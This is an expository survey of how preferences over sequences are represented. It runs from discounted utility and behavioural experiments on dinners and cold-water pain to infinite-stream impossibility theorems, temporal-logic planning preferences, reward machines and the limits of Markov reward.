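Suppose someone plans three Saturday dinners, each at home, at a French restaurant, or at a lobster restaurant, and eats at home on every later Saturday. Each condition rules out holding both preferences in its row.

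| Condition | First preference | Second preference |
|---|---|---|
| Separability | (home, French, home) ≻ (French, home, home) | (French, home, lobster) ≻ (home, French, lobster) |
| Stationarity | (French, home, home) ≻ (home, lobster, home) | (home, home, lobster) ≻ (home, French, home) |

In the first row, the two preferences differ only in the third dinner, which is the same on both sides of each comparison. In the second row, both sequences in the second preference start with a dinner at home. Without that dinner, they are the same two sequences as in the first preference, but ranked the opposite way.

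A person can violate stationarity and still have an additive score. Suppose the French dinner is worth 1, the lobster 2 and a dinner at home 0, and the three weeks have weights 1, 0.4 and 0.36. French food this week scores higher than lobster next week (1 against 0.8), but lobster in two weeks scores higher than French food next week (0.72 against 0.4). If this person uses the same weights every week, counting from the current week, she will plan to skip French food next week and wait for the lobster, but when next week comes she will choose the French food. Bleichrodt and colleagues call stationarity the most critical condition empirically. Violations of it led economists to develop models in which the discount factor changes with the delay.

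When both conditions hold, the formula follows from a short chain of reasoning. Separability lets us write the score of a sequence as one term for the first period plus another for the rest. By stationarity, the person ranks the rest in the same way as whole sequences, so its term is a rescaled copy of the whole score:

U(x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = u(x₀) + δU(x₁, x₂, …).

Repeatedly applying this equation to the part after δ gives the discounted sum. The discount factor δ must be below 1 because raising the value of every period by 1 adds 1 + δ + δ² + … to the score, and this sum would otherwise be infinite.

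The full theorem of Bleichrodt and colleagues also requires that preferences form a weak order and satisfy a continuity condition, that the first period matters, that every sequence has an equally good constant sequence, and that the sufficiently distant future has little effect on any preference. The preferences then determine δ exactly and u up to the choice of a zero point and a unit.

The condition about the distant future fixes a problem in Koopmans's theory. Koopmans applied his axioms to all possible sequences. If u has no upper limit, some sequence has outcomes worth 1, 1/δ, 1/δ² and so on. Each adds 1 to the score, so the sum is infinite. His axioms therefore hold only if u is bounded, a restriction he had not intended. In the newer version, u can be unbounded if the person ranks only sequences with finite scores. For example, if consumption grows by 3% a year and its value is proportional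 to its amount, δ must be below 1/1.03 (about 0.97) for the score to be finite.

### Dinners that get better

A discounted sum is always highest when the best outcome comes first, the second best next, and so on. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, tested this on 95 Harvard undergraduates. Dinner at a fancy French restaurant appealed to 86% of them more than dinner at a local Greek one, and 80% of that group wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when they chose the order of both dinners, held a month apart, 57% put the French dinner second.

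No pair of weights is consistent with both answers. Wanting the single dinner sooner means the first month has more weight than the second, and wanting the better dinner second means the first month has less. If both percentages refer to the same students, at least 37% of them gave both answers.

The pattern was the same when the other dinner was at home instead of at the Greek restaurant. This is a bigger problem because most people eat at home on most nights, so a French dinner in one month is practically the same option as a French dinner in one month and dinner at home in two months. If people rank the same options differently when the description changes, no order on sequences, additive or not, can fit their answers.

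In another experiment, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 48 visitors to a Chicago museum to schedule one weekend with an irritating aunt and one with friends.

| Dates of the two weekends | Aunt first | Friends first |
|---|---|---|
| This weekend and the next | 43 | 5 |
| This weekend and in 26 weeks | 25 | 23 |
| In 26 weeks and in 27 weeks | 40 | 8 |

If a person would see the aunt first on any two consecutive weekends, each weekend must have more weight than the one before. The weekend in 26 weeks must then have more weight than this weekend, so the person should see the aunt first in the second row too. Loewenstein and Prelec treat the typical answers as a contradiction, but a narrow majority chose to see the aunt first in that row. Still, at least 10 of the 48 people must have put the aunt first in the first and third rows and the friends first in the second.

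The clearest evidence against separability comes from choices like those in the first row of the earlier table. Of 37 Yale undergraduates, most preferred (home, French, home) to (French, home, home), but 54% preferred (French, home, lobster) to (home, French, lobster). Loewenstein and Prelec then spread the same dinners over five weekends, adding a dinner at home between consecutive dinners, and asked 51 museum visitors. Without the lobster, 88% chose to have the French dinner in the third week rather than the first. With a lobster dinner in the fifth week, 51% chose the first week, so at least 39% must have switched.

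The extra weekends in the longer version show that the additive model can't be repaired just by adding interaction terms for neighbouring weeks, which would let a person like or dislike a change from one week to the next. The French and lobster dinners are never in neighbouring weeks in that version, so adding the lobster changes these terms equally for both options. The interaction has to span several weeks.

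### What an additive score would need

To fit a preference for improving sequences, an additive score has to give later periods more weight, which means a constant discount factor δ would have to be above 1. But with the same weights, a single French dinner would also score higher the later it came, and most students did not want to postpone it. If there were no last period, postponing the dinner again would always raise the score, so it would never take place.

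Loewenstein and Prelec propose a score that depends on the shape of the whole sequence. For each period t, they take the utility that the person would have received by then if the total had been spread evenly, and subtract the utility actually received by then. The difference dₜ is positive if the person has more than an even share still to come. The score is

total utility + β × Σdₜ + σ × Σ|dₜ|.

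A positive β means that the person likes improvement, and a negative σ means that they like an even spread. With β = 0.2 and σ = −0.3, and the same values for the dinners as before, the score gives both of the students' typical choices:

| Sequence | Total | d₁ and d₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, home, home | 1 | −2/3 and −1/3 | 0.5 |
| home, French, home | 1 | 1/3 and −1/3 | 0.8 |
| French, home, lobster | 3 | 0 and 1 | 2.9 |
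| home, French, lobster | 3 | 1 and 1 | 2.8 |

If σ is 0, the score is additive again, with weights that rise steadily over time. For three periods and β = 0.2, the weights are 0.8, 1 and 1.2. They fit a preference for improving sequences but not the switch caused by the lobster. The weights also depend on how many periods the person has in mind. Adding a fourth period changes them to 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3.

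The model also fits the evidence less well than it first appears to. Loewenstein and Prelec expected β to be larger than −σ, which would mean that people like improvement but dislike decline more than they like improvement. But a person who prefers (French, home, lobster) to (home, French, lobster) must have β smaller than −σ, which means they dislike improvement beyond an even spread.

The period people have in mind also matters in practice. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 101 museum visitors when they would use two coupons for expensive dinners. The median delay for the second dinner was 8 weeks with no deadline, but 26 weeks with a two-year deadline. A deadline only removes dates, so it should not make anyone with a fixed preference order choose a later date. The visitors may have been spreading the dinners over whatever period the question suggested.

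### The longer trial in cold water

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports an experiment in which 32 male students each went through two painful trials. In the short trial, they held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long one, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water slowly warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one.

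The students had also reported their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds it averaged about 8.4 in both trials, and it fell by 2.65 points in the last part of the long trial. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly. Reporting discomfort might have drawn attention to the end, so Kahneman and colleagues repeated the experiment without the reports, and 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

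These choices fit the peak-end rule, under which people judge an episode by its most intense moment and its last one, and largely ignore how long it lasted. In an earlier study, people rated episodes that another person had supposedly suffered, each described by a series of discomfort levels at five-minute intervals. A combination of the peak and the end accounted for 94% of the variation in their ratings, and adding duration explained only 3% more. Participants judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8.

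A score that averages the peak and the end gives the same result. The score is 8 for the shorter series, which ends at its peak, and 6 for the longer one, which has the same peak but ends at 4. Adding a moment of pain that is milder than the last one lowers the end without changing the peak, so the episode seems better. This violates what Kahneman and colleagues call temporal monotonicity, the rule that added pain must make an episode worse. An additive score follows this rule with any discount factor, as long as every painful moment counts against the episode. In this example, total discomfort rises from 15 to 19.

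The peak-end rule resembles the lifting rules that judge a set by its best and worst members. It needs only two numbers for a sequence of any length, but it gives a minute of severe pain the same score as an hour if both have the same peak and end.

Later evidence supports the rule in general but not for every kind of experience. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All’s well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined the results of many studies and found a large peak-end effect, stronger than the effects of duration, the beginning or the trend. But peaks and ends tend to correlate with the average, so even if these two moments predict people's judgments well, that does not prove that people ignore the others. *The Hedonics of Debt* found a similar pattern for car loans. Its experiments raised the total price of a car to 40% above retail. People were much less willing to buy when the increase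 came from larger monthly or final payments, but a longer loan had no significant effect.

Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, failed to replicate an earlier finding about gifts. The peak-end rule predicts that people will be less satisfied with a very good gift followed by one that is not as good than with the very good gift alone. In three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97, Mah and Bernstein found no such effect at any age. One possible reason is that people treat two gifts as a bundle they now own, rather than as an episode with an ending.

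### Choosing and having reason to choose

These experiments show that a discounted sum often fails to predict what people choose. They don't establish whether it is a good guide to what people should choose, and the answer may differ between the dinners and the cold water.

There can be good reasons to save the French dinner for later, such as the pleasure of looking forward to it and avoiding the disappointment of a worse dinner after a better one, both of which Loewenstein and Prelec mention. An additive score could count these feelings if u measured how each week feels rather than what the person eats. But the value of a week would then depend on the dinners in other weeks, so the score would no longer be additive in the dinners.

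The choice of the longer trial is harder to defend. Kahneman and colleagues call it a mistake, because none of the students mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. On average, the students said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, even though it contained all the pain of the short one. Most knew that it had lasted longer but did not use this when choosing. Kahneman and colleagues also doubt that anyone would have kept their hand in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds.

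They still leave open which preference should count. Suppose a doctor could add a few minutes of milder pain to a procedure so that patients would remember it more favourably. Few patients would agree to this in advance, but those who had experienced both versions would tend to choose the longer one again. Experience usually makes a choice better informed, but here it also creates a misleading memory. A better memory could have some value, for example if it made patients more willing to return for treatment. It should then be counted as a benefit, but the added pain should still be counted too.

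Impatience raises the same question. People discount the future, but this does not show that later wellbeing matters less, especially when it is other people who will be living then. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" in 1928. But without discounting, sequences that never end are very difficult to rank.

### Sequences without an end

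If δ is 1, a sequence worth 1 in every period and a sequence worth 2 in every period both have an infinite sum, although the second is plainly better. Zame (2007) lists some alternatives in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* One is to compare long-run averages. This ranks the second sequence higher, but an improvement in only finitely many periods doesn't change the average. Another is the overtaking criterion, which ranks one sequence above another if the running total of the differences between them eventually stays above some positive number. This criterion counts an improvement in a single period, but it cannot rank (1, 0, 1, 0, …) against (0, 1, 0, 1, …), because the running total keeps returning to 0.

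Someone who wants to treat all periods alike while respecting every improvement needs an order with two properties:

- Anonymity: swapping the utilities of finitely many periods gives an equally good sequence.
- Strong Pareto: a sequence is better than another if it is better in at least one period and worse in none.

Any finite sum has both properties. An order is continuous if small enough changes to all periods never reverse a strict preference. Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no continuous weak order on infinite sequences has both properties. In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed that no utility function, continuous or not, can represent a weak order on infinite sequences that has both. A weak order on an infinite set, unlike one on a finite set, may have no utility function.

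Their result holds even if every period is either good, worth 1, or bad, worth 0. Suppose that a function W did give each sequence a number in keeping with the two properties. A contradiction follows in four steps:

1. Match each period with a different fraction between 0 and 1, so that every fraction is used. For any real number p between 0 and 1, let x(p) be the sequence that is good in exactly the periods whose fractions are below p.
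2. Let y(p) be the same sequence with one bad period made good. By strong Pareto, W is higher for y(p) than for x(p), which leaves a gap between the two numbers.
3. If q is larger than p, then x(q) is good whenever x(p) is, and in infinitely many other periods too. By anonymity, we can move the extra good period in y(p) to one of these without changing W. Every good period in y(p) is then also good in x(q), which still has others, so W is higher for x(q) than for y(p).
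4. The gaps for different values of p therefore never overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, so there must be at least as many fractions as real numbers between 0 and 1. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so W cannot exist.

### Orders that nobody can describe

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that an order with both properties exists. He started with a partial order that ranks one sequence above another if rearranging finitely many of the first sequence's periods makes it at least as good as the second in every period and better in some. He then used a general theorem to extend this to a weak order. The theorem relies on the axiom of choice, which says that one can pick a member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even without a rule for choosing them.

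*Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers 2009) describes another construction, which compares the total utility of two sequences after each period. It uses an ultrafilter, which specifies which sets of periods are large enough to settle a comparison. Exactly one of any set and its complement counts as large, and no finite set does. After an odd number of periods, (1, 0, 1, 0, …) is ahead of (0, 1, 0, 1, …), and after an even number they are level. The first sequence is therefore better if the odd numbers count as large, and the two are equal if the even numbers do. The two properties don't determine which of these holds, and specifying an ultrafilter requires infinitely many such choices.

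The construction can also favour early utility. It ranks (1, 0, 0, …) above (½, ¼, ⅛, …), although both sum to 1, because the running total of the second sequence is always below 1.

Zame proved that this reliance on the axiom of choice is unavoidable. Suppose that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that an order satisfies anonymity and prefers any sequence that is better in every period. If we draw two sequences at random, the probability that the order ranks the first at least as high as the second is undefined. Zame infers that the weaker choice axiom used in most of economics is not enough to prove that such an order exists. Even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can define a specific order and prove that it has these properties. Lauwers reached a similar conclusion with a different argument, for sequences of good and bad periods.

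Zame also claimed that such an order must treat almost all pairs of sequences as equally good. Greinecker and Nielsen, in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?: Correction*, show that this is wrong, because a small change to Svensson's construction gives an order that strictly ranks almost all pairs. Zame's other results still hold, so the remaining difficulty is that nobody can say how such an order ranks the pairs.

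A utility function can become possible again if fewer improvements have to raise a sequence's rank. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) requires a higher rank only when a sequence is worse than another in no period and better in all but finitely many. If utilities are whole numbers from 1 up, the paper's function gives a higher rank to the sequence with fewer periods at level 1, or if they tie, to the one with fewer at level 2, and so on. It satisfies stationarity and treats all periods alike. But if the lowest level that occurs infinitely often is the same in two sequences, and they have equally many periods at each level below it, higher levels don't affect the ranking. The function therefore ranks (1, 2, 1, 2, …) no higher than (1, 1, 1, 1, …), although the first sequence is better in half of all periods.

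Dubey and Laguzzi prove that such a function exists exactly when the possible utilities do not include an increasing series with no lowest or highest member. The numbers between 0 and 1 include one, such as …, ⅛, ¼, ½, ¾, ⅞, …. When the utilities include such a series, no function meets both anonymity and even the weaker demand, and every weak order that meets both depends, again, on the axiom of choice.

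## Ranking sequences by patterns in time

A gardener wants sun on the day after rain, and rain on the day after sun. No score that adds up a value for each day can represent this preference, even if the values of sun and rain differ from day to day. The gardener prefers (rain, sun) to (rain, rain), so sun must be worth more than rain on the second day. But the gardener also prefers (sun, rain) to (sun, sun), so sun must be worth less than rain on that same day.

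Someone who needs cash from the bank before going to the shop has a similar preference. Starting at the bank is better than starting at home if the shop comes next, but it makes no difference if the person is at home next. The bank visit has no value of its own and only needs to come before the shop, however long the gap. In a day with ten time slots, the two visits can occur in the right order in 45 ways. Interaction terms would need an entry for each, but the single pattern "bank before shop" covers them all.

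### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic is a notation for such patterns. It starts with statements about one moment, such as "at the bank", and combines them using "and", "or", "not" and operators that refer to time. The main ones are:

| Formula | When it is true at a given moment |
|---|---|
| next A | there is a following moment, and A is true then |
| always A | A is true now and at every later moment |
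| eventually A | A is true now or at some later moment |
| A until B | B is true now or later, and A is true at every moment from now until just before then |

A sequence satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the sequence's first moment. For example, the sequence (home, bank, shop) satisfies the formula "not at the shop until at the bank", because the person is at home until they reach the bank. The sequence (home, shop, bank) does not, because the shop comes before the bank. But (home, bank, home) also satisfies the formula, although the person never gets to the shop. A formula that also requires the visit to the shop is "not at the shop until at the bank, and eventually at the shop".

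Half of the gardener's preference can be written as "always, if it rains, then next it is sunny". A sequence that ends with a rainy day violates this formula, because the last day has no next day. If that shouldn't count as a failure, the formula needs an exception for the last day.

A single formula only divides sequences into those that satisfy it and those that don't. A finer ranking requires comparing or combining several conditions.

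### Rules about the past

One approach is to let conditional preference statements refer to earlier moments, as in "if it rained yesterday, prefer sun to rain today". In *Temporal Conditional Preferences over Sequences of Objects* (2007), de Amo and Giacometti introduced TPref, a language of such rules that generalises CP-nets. Ribeiro, Barioni and colleagues, in *Finding Top-k Sequences over Data Streams according to Temporal Conditional Preferences*, describe a refinement called StreamPref, which handles data that arrive continuously. Their example is a football coach who follows each player's position, the direction of movement and whether the team has the ball. Two of the coach's rules are:

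- Moving sideways is better than moving forward, whether or not the team has the ball.
- If the team has just lost the ball after having it throughout, and the player was in an advanced position a moment ago, midfield is better than the advanced position.

To compare two sequences, one finds the first moment at which they differ. A rule applies if its condition is true in both sequences at that moment, one sequence has the preferred value and the other has the worse value, and all other attributes are equal, except any that the rule ignores. Because the sequences are identical before that moment, any condition about earlier moments is true in both or in neither.

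Suppose three sequences start with the same two moments, in which the team has the ball and the player is in an advanced position. They differ at the third moment:

| Sequence | Position | Ball | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | midfield | kept | sideways |
| B | midfield | lost | forward |
| C | advanced | lost | forward |

The rule about direction puts A above B, and the rule about losing the ball puts B above C. A is therefore better than C, although they differ in all three attributes.

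Nothing after the first difference affects the comparison. If a diner's only rule is that French food is better than eating at home, a French dinner tonight followed by a hundred dinners at home ranks above a dinner at home tonight followed by a hundred French ones. Ribeiro and colleagues plan to study comparisons that also depend on what comes after the first difference.

As with CP-nets, comparing two sequences may require searching for a chain of rules. For z sequences of length n and m rules, comparing every pair takes time proportional to z²(n + mᵐ) in the worst case. Ribeiro and colleagues reduce this to znm⁴ by storing the sequences in a tree, where sequences with the same beginning share a branch. In their tests on artificial data, the tree was faster in every setting and used slightly more memory.

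### Formulas about two histories

A person may want to reach the bank as early as possible. Whether one plan is better than another in this respect depends on the time of the visit in both, so a formula about a single sequence cannot express the comparison. Schaub, Delgrande and Tompits, in *A General Framework for Expressing Preferences in Causal Reasoning and Planning*, therefore use formulas about pairs of histories, where a history is a sequence of alternating states and actions. Each part of a formula has a label that shows which history it describes. For the bank, the formula is:

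- There are times i and j, with j earlier than i, such that the person first reaches the bank at time j in history H and at time i in history L.

History H is at least as good as history L if the formula is true of the pair. Such a formula can define almost any relation, including one that isn't transitive. Schaub and colleagues can then add the comparisons implied by chains of existing ones and look for histories with no better alternative.

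When a person has several wishes, each history satisfies a set of them, so ranking histories means ranking sets of wishes. Schaub and colleagues consider a monkey that prefers bananas to coconuts. Their main rule makes history H at least as good as history L if, for every wish that only L satisfies, there is a wish at least as important that only H satisfies. Like Gärdenfors's rule for sets, this rule is not always transitive.

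Preferences about order, such as the monkey wanting its appetiser before its main course, need a separate rule. Under this rule, H is at least as good as L when H violates no order preference that L satisfies. A meal without an appetiser doesn't violate the monkey's preference, so it ranks equal to a meal in the right order. Ranking it lower requires a separate preference for having an appetiser.

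Schaub and colleagues prove that deciding whether any history of a given length satisfies a formula about single histories is PSPACE-complete. Checking a given history is easier, because one can try every time point for each variable, such as i or j. They call this check polynomial, but the exponent in their bound is the number of variables, so the check takes polynomial time only if that number has a fixed limit. For example, a history with ten steps has 11 time points, so two variables require at most 121 combinations, while ten require almost 26 billion.

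### Scoring and combining wishes

Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith (2011), in *Specifying and computing preferred plans*, make any two plans comparable by giving each plan a score. In their language, LPP, users list temporal formulas from best to worst and give each a value from 0 (ideal) to 1 (worst). A plan gets the value of the first formula it satisfies, or 1 if it satisfies none.

In their example, Claire, who is tired, wants to end the evening at home and no longer hungry. She scores her options for food and convenience, and lower numbers are better. For food, she gives spaghetti 0, pizza 0.4 and crêpes 0.5. For convenience, she gives a takeaway 0, cooking without leaving home 0.2, a restaurant 0.7 and cooking after a trip to the shop 0.9. The last two columns show two ways of combining the scores.

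| Plan | Food | Convenience | Worse score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeaway pizza | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Crêpes made at home | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Spaghetti at a restaurant | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Spaghetti made after a trip to the shop | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The pizza wins under both. If food matters most and convenience only breaks ties, the restaurant wins and the crêpes come last. The pizza also wins under a rule that LPP calls leximin, which compares each plan's better score first and then its other score. The crêpes come last again, behind both spaghetti plans, because each spaghetti plan has one perfect score.

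All of these methods produce weak orders, but Claire has to supply the values. Adding them also assumes that a loss of 0.2 in food matters as much as a loss of 0.2 in convenience. Comparing plans only by their worse score avoids adding but creates ties, since a plan that scores 0.7 and 0 ranks no better than one that scores 0.7 twice. *Planning with Qualitative Temporal Preferences*, by Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith, presented the first version of the language and included a rule that breaks such ties by the more important wish.

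PDDL3, an extension of a standard language for planning problems, lets the user give each temporal wish a penalty, and the planner looks for a plan with the lowest total penalty for violated wishes. If the penalty is 5 for going to the shop before the bank and 2 for missing lunch, a plan that misses lunch is better than one that visits the two places in the wrong order. This works like weighted goals, except that the goals describe a whole sequence. The 2006 International Planning Competition included a track for such problems.

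### Rewriting a formula after each step

Bienvenu and colleagues built a planner, PPlan, that constructs plans one action at a time. To avoid checking a growing plan from the beginning after every action, PPlan replaces each formula with what remains to be satisfied:

- "Next A" becomes A.
- "Always A" becomes "A now, and always A".
- "Eventually A" becomes "A now, or eventually A".
- "A until B" becomes "B now, or both A now and A until B".

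PPlan then replaces the parts about "now" with true or false and simplifies the result. For the errand with the bank and the shop, this gives:

| Step | Visits in the right order | What remains | Visits in the wrong order | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | home | the whole formula | home | the whole formula |
| 2 | bank | eventually at the shop | shop | false |
| 3 | shop | true | bank | false |

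PPlan therefore needs only the current state and the remaining formulas to score a plan. Rewriting can make a formula exponentially longer, although simplification usually keeps it short.

The remaining formulas also guide the search. PPlan gives each partial plan an optimistic score, which assumes that everything not yet ruled out will come true, so no completion of the plan can score better. PPlan always extends the partial plan with the best optimistic score, so when a complete plan reaches the front of the queue, no other plan can score better. The user has to set a maximum plan length, because otherwise PPlan might keep extending a plan that still looks perfect but never reaches the goal.

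Bienvenu and colleagues tested PPlan on 60 versions of the dinner problem. They compared it with breadth-first search, which tries short plans before longer ones, and depth-first search, which follows one plan as far as possible before trying another. PPlan extended fewer partial plans than either method in more than 50 of the problems, often by a factor of ten or more. In one typical case, PPlan extended 29 partial plans, while breadth-first search extended 1,975 and depth-first search extended 1,113. In most of the exceptions, PPlan found the best plan quickly but had to keep searching to rule out a better one. The other methods could stop sooner because the researchers had given them the best score in advance.

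The hardest problem required 51,753 partial plans. Forbidding two drives in a row and requiring eating immediately after any cooking or ordering reduced this to 8,157. Most of the best plans had six or fewer actions, so the experiments do not show how well the method handles long plans. Deciding whether any plan satisfies a temporal formula is PSPACE-complete, as is ordinary planning.

PPlan's optimistic score doesn't measure progress toward satisfying preferences. If Claire wants to clean the kitchen and eat pizza at some point, a plan in which she has already done one of them gets the same optimistic score as a plan in which she has done neither, because either plan could still end with both done. Jorge Baier and McIlraith later addressed this by translating the formulas into automata, which record progress. In some problems, their planner extended only about a tenth as many partial plans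 as PPlan.

### Automata and reward machines

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of memory states that moves between them as events occur. Rewriting the errand formula can produce only four results: the whole formula, "eventually at the shop", true and false. Each result can serve as a state, so the formula can be translated into an automaton by working out every possible rewriting in advance.

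| Current state | After a visit to the bank | After a visit to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Start | cash in hand | failed |
| Cash in hand | cash in hand | done |
| Done | done | done |
| Failed | failed | failed |

The state doesn't change when the person is anywhere else. The automaton does not record how long ago the person visited the bank, because the errand doesn't depend on that.

A reward machine is an automaton that also outputs a reward when it changes state. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) defines it by its states, the events it responds to, a rule for moving between states and a rule that assigns a number to each move. For the errand, the machine could give 1 for the move from "cash in hand" to "done" and 0 for everything else. A reward that depended only on the person's location would have to be the same whether they entered the shop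 with or without cash.

An agent that learns by trial and error can treat its location and the machine's state as one combined state. The reward then depends only on the current combined state and the next one, so standard learning algorithms apply. A robot running the errand on a grid of 25 squares has 100 combined states to learn about instead of 25 locations.

Combining patterns multiplies the number of memory states. If the robot must also visit the library before the café, a second four-state machine brings the total to 16, because each errand can be at any stage regardless of the other. Ten such errands have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 memory states, or about 26 million states when combined with the robot's position on the grid. The ten machines are easy to store separately, with 40 states in all, but the robot may still have to learn what to do in each combination.

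The number of states also depends on the kind of pattern. To check that a robot visits ten places in a fixed order, ignoring visits made too early, a machine needs only 11 states, one for each number of places completed. If the robot may visit them in any order, the machine needs a state for each of the 1,024 possible sets of places visited so far. Even a short formula about one place can need a large machine. To check whether the robot was at the shop exactly ten steps before the end, when the end could come at any step, a machine must keep track of which of the most recent steps were at the shop, which also takes at least 1,024 states.

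Numerical rewards make every pair of sequences comparable. *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (2025) and *Privacy-preserving Nash Equilibrium Synthesis with Partially Ordered Temporal Objectives* (2025) replace rewards with preference automata, which have a preorder on their states. Two sequences compare the same way as the states they end in. For the errand, one could rank "done" above the other three states and leave "start" and "failed" uncompared.

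### Learning from an automaton's comparisons

A designer who knows the right order of steps may not know what rewards to attach to them. Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, use an automaton only to compare trajectories, and then learn a reward function from the comparisons. One of their methods gives each trajectory the score

a × (number of steps completed in order) − b × (distance to the next goal),

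with a much larger than b. Suppose that a is 10 and b is 1. A robot that has visited the bank and is three squares from the shop scores 7, while one that is still a square away from the bank scores −1. Only the order of the scores matters, so the learning algorithm receives the information that the first trajectory is better, not that it is better by 8.

The algorithm then looks for rewards that give the better trajectory in each pair a higher total, by at least a fixed margin. These rewards depend on the automaton's state as well as the robot's surroundings, so a visit to the shop with cash can receive a different reward from one without. The simpler version learns the rewards once, from random trajectories. The other repeatedly trains the robot, compares its new trajectories and updates the rewards.

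Alinejad and colleagues tested the approach on six tasks with steps in a required order, such as collecting a key, a sword and a shield before fighting a dragon. They report that it outperformed reward machines and a method based on temporal logic. Their reward machine gave a reward of 1 for every correct move between states and subtracted 0.1 for every step, so the result doesn't show that the approach would outperform reward machines with other values. The comparisons also contained information that this machine lacked, because the score includes the distance to the next goal.

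They also prove that the learned behaviour is close to the best possible, under the strong assumption that the learned total reward is numerically close to the true one for most trajectories. Comparisons alone cannot ensure this, because many different sets of totals put the trajectories in the same order.

Other researchers try to infer the machine from behaviour. If a robot at the same crossroads sometimes heads for the bank and sometimes for the shop, its location alone may not explain the choice, which suggests that its task depends on what happened earlier. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) studies this problem when the learner observes only part of how the robot chooses actions. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) assume that the learner is given no rewards, machine states or labels such as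 "bank" or "shop". They show which trajectories contain enough information to learn the machine. In an active version, the learner requests continuations of particular trajectories, so it needs less data.

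## Reward functions as orders over an agent's trajectories

Most learning agents use a Markov reward function rather than a reward machine. The function scores each step from the current state and action alone. These rewards imply a ranking of all trajectories, even though the designer never ranks them directly.

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, one of which is the start, a set of actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. With a reward function r and a discount factor γ, a trajectory has the return

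r(s₀, a₀) + γr(s₁, a₁) + γ²r(s₂, a₂) + …

Ranking trajectories by their return gives a weak order. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Since chance may affect what happens, a policy leads to a probability distribution over trajectories, and we rank policies by their expected return. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a reward function and a discount factor in this way to represent a designer's preferences over trajectories and probability distributions over them.

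This representation is compact and easy to plan with. An environment with 100 states and four actions needs 400 rewards, but it has about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ deterministic policies. Dynamic programming finds the best policy without comparing them. It sets the value of each state to the highest available sum of the immediate reward and γ times the expected value of the next state, and repeats this until the values converge. Each round covers only 400 state-action pairs. The method works because the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there.

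### Two different meals

Suppose a robot cooks lunch and then dinner, choosing fish or meat each time, and the household wants two different dishes. Let a and b be the rewards for fish and meat at lunch, and c and d the rewards for fish and meat at dinner.

| Policy | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Fish, then meat | yes | a + γd |
| Meat, then fish | yes | b + γc |
| Fish twice | no | a + γc |
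| Meat twice | no | b + γd |

The two acceptable returns add up to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the acceptable total would be larger. Therefore, no Markov reward function can rank both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones, whatever the discount factor. This is the same kind of contradiction that the cancellation condition rules out for additive orders.

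The robot can still learn to cook an acceptable pair of meals, because a reward of 1 for fish at lunch and another 1 for meat at dinner makes "fish, then meat" the best policy. But these rewards also make "meat, then fish" the worst, so a robot that has run out of fish by dinner time would misjudge which other plans were acceptable if it relied on the rewards.

### What Markov reward cannot express

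Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider a designer who knows what she wants and has to convey it to an agent through rewards. Her task can take three forms:

- a set of acceptable policies;
- a partial order on policies;
- a partial order on trajectories of a fixed length.

They prove that for each of these forms, some environment has a task of that form that no Markov reward function expresses. Their proof uses an example like the two meals. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, informally restate the theorem as if every environment had such a task, but an environment with only one state is a counterexample. There, a reward of 1 for every acceptable action and 0 for every other action expresses any set of acceptable policies.

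The result also depends on what counts as expressing a set. On a strict reading, the acceptable policies, and no others, must tie for the highest return. On a looser one, each acceptable policy only needs a higher return than every unacceptable policy. The four policies for the two meals form 15 non-empty sets, of which Markov rewards can express 9 on the strict reading and 13 on the looser one. "Fish at least once" is one of the four sets they can express only on the looser reading. If its three acceptable policies tie, cooking meat twice ties with them, but a reward of 1 for each fish meal gives all three a higher return than cooking meat twice. Markov rewards cannot express "different dishes" or "the same dish twice" on either reading.

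Abel and colleagues give another example, a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A less interesting failure occurs when a task accepts one policy and rejects another that differs only in what it does in a state the agent never reaches. The two policies have the same return, so no reward can make one acceptable and the other not.

#### Testing a task

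Linear programming can find suitable rewards or show that none exist, as it can for the weights of an additive order. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weight for each state and action is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes that action in that state. Each requirement on the policies is therefore a linear inequality in the rewards.

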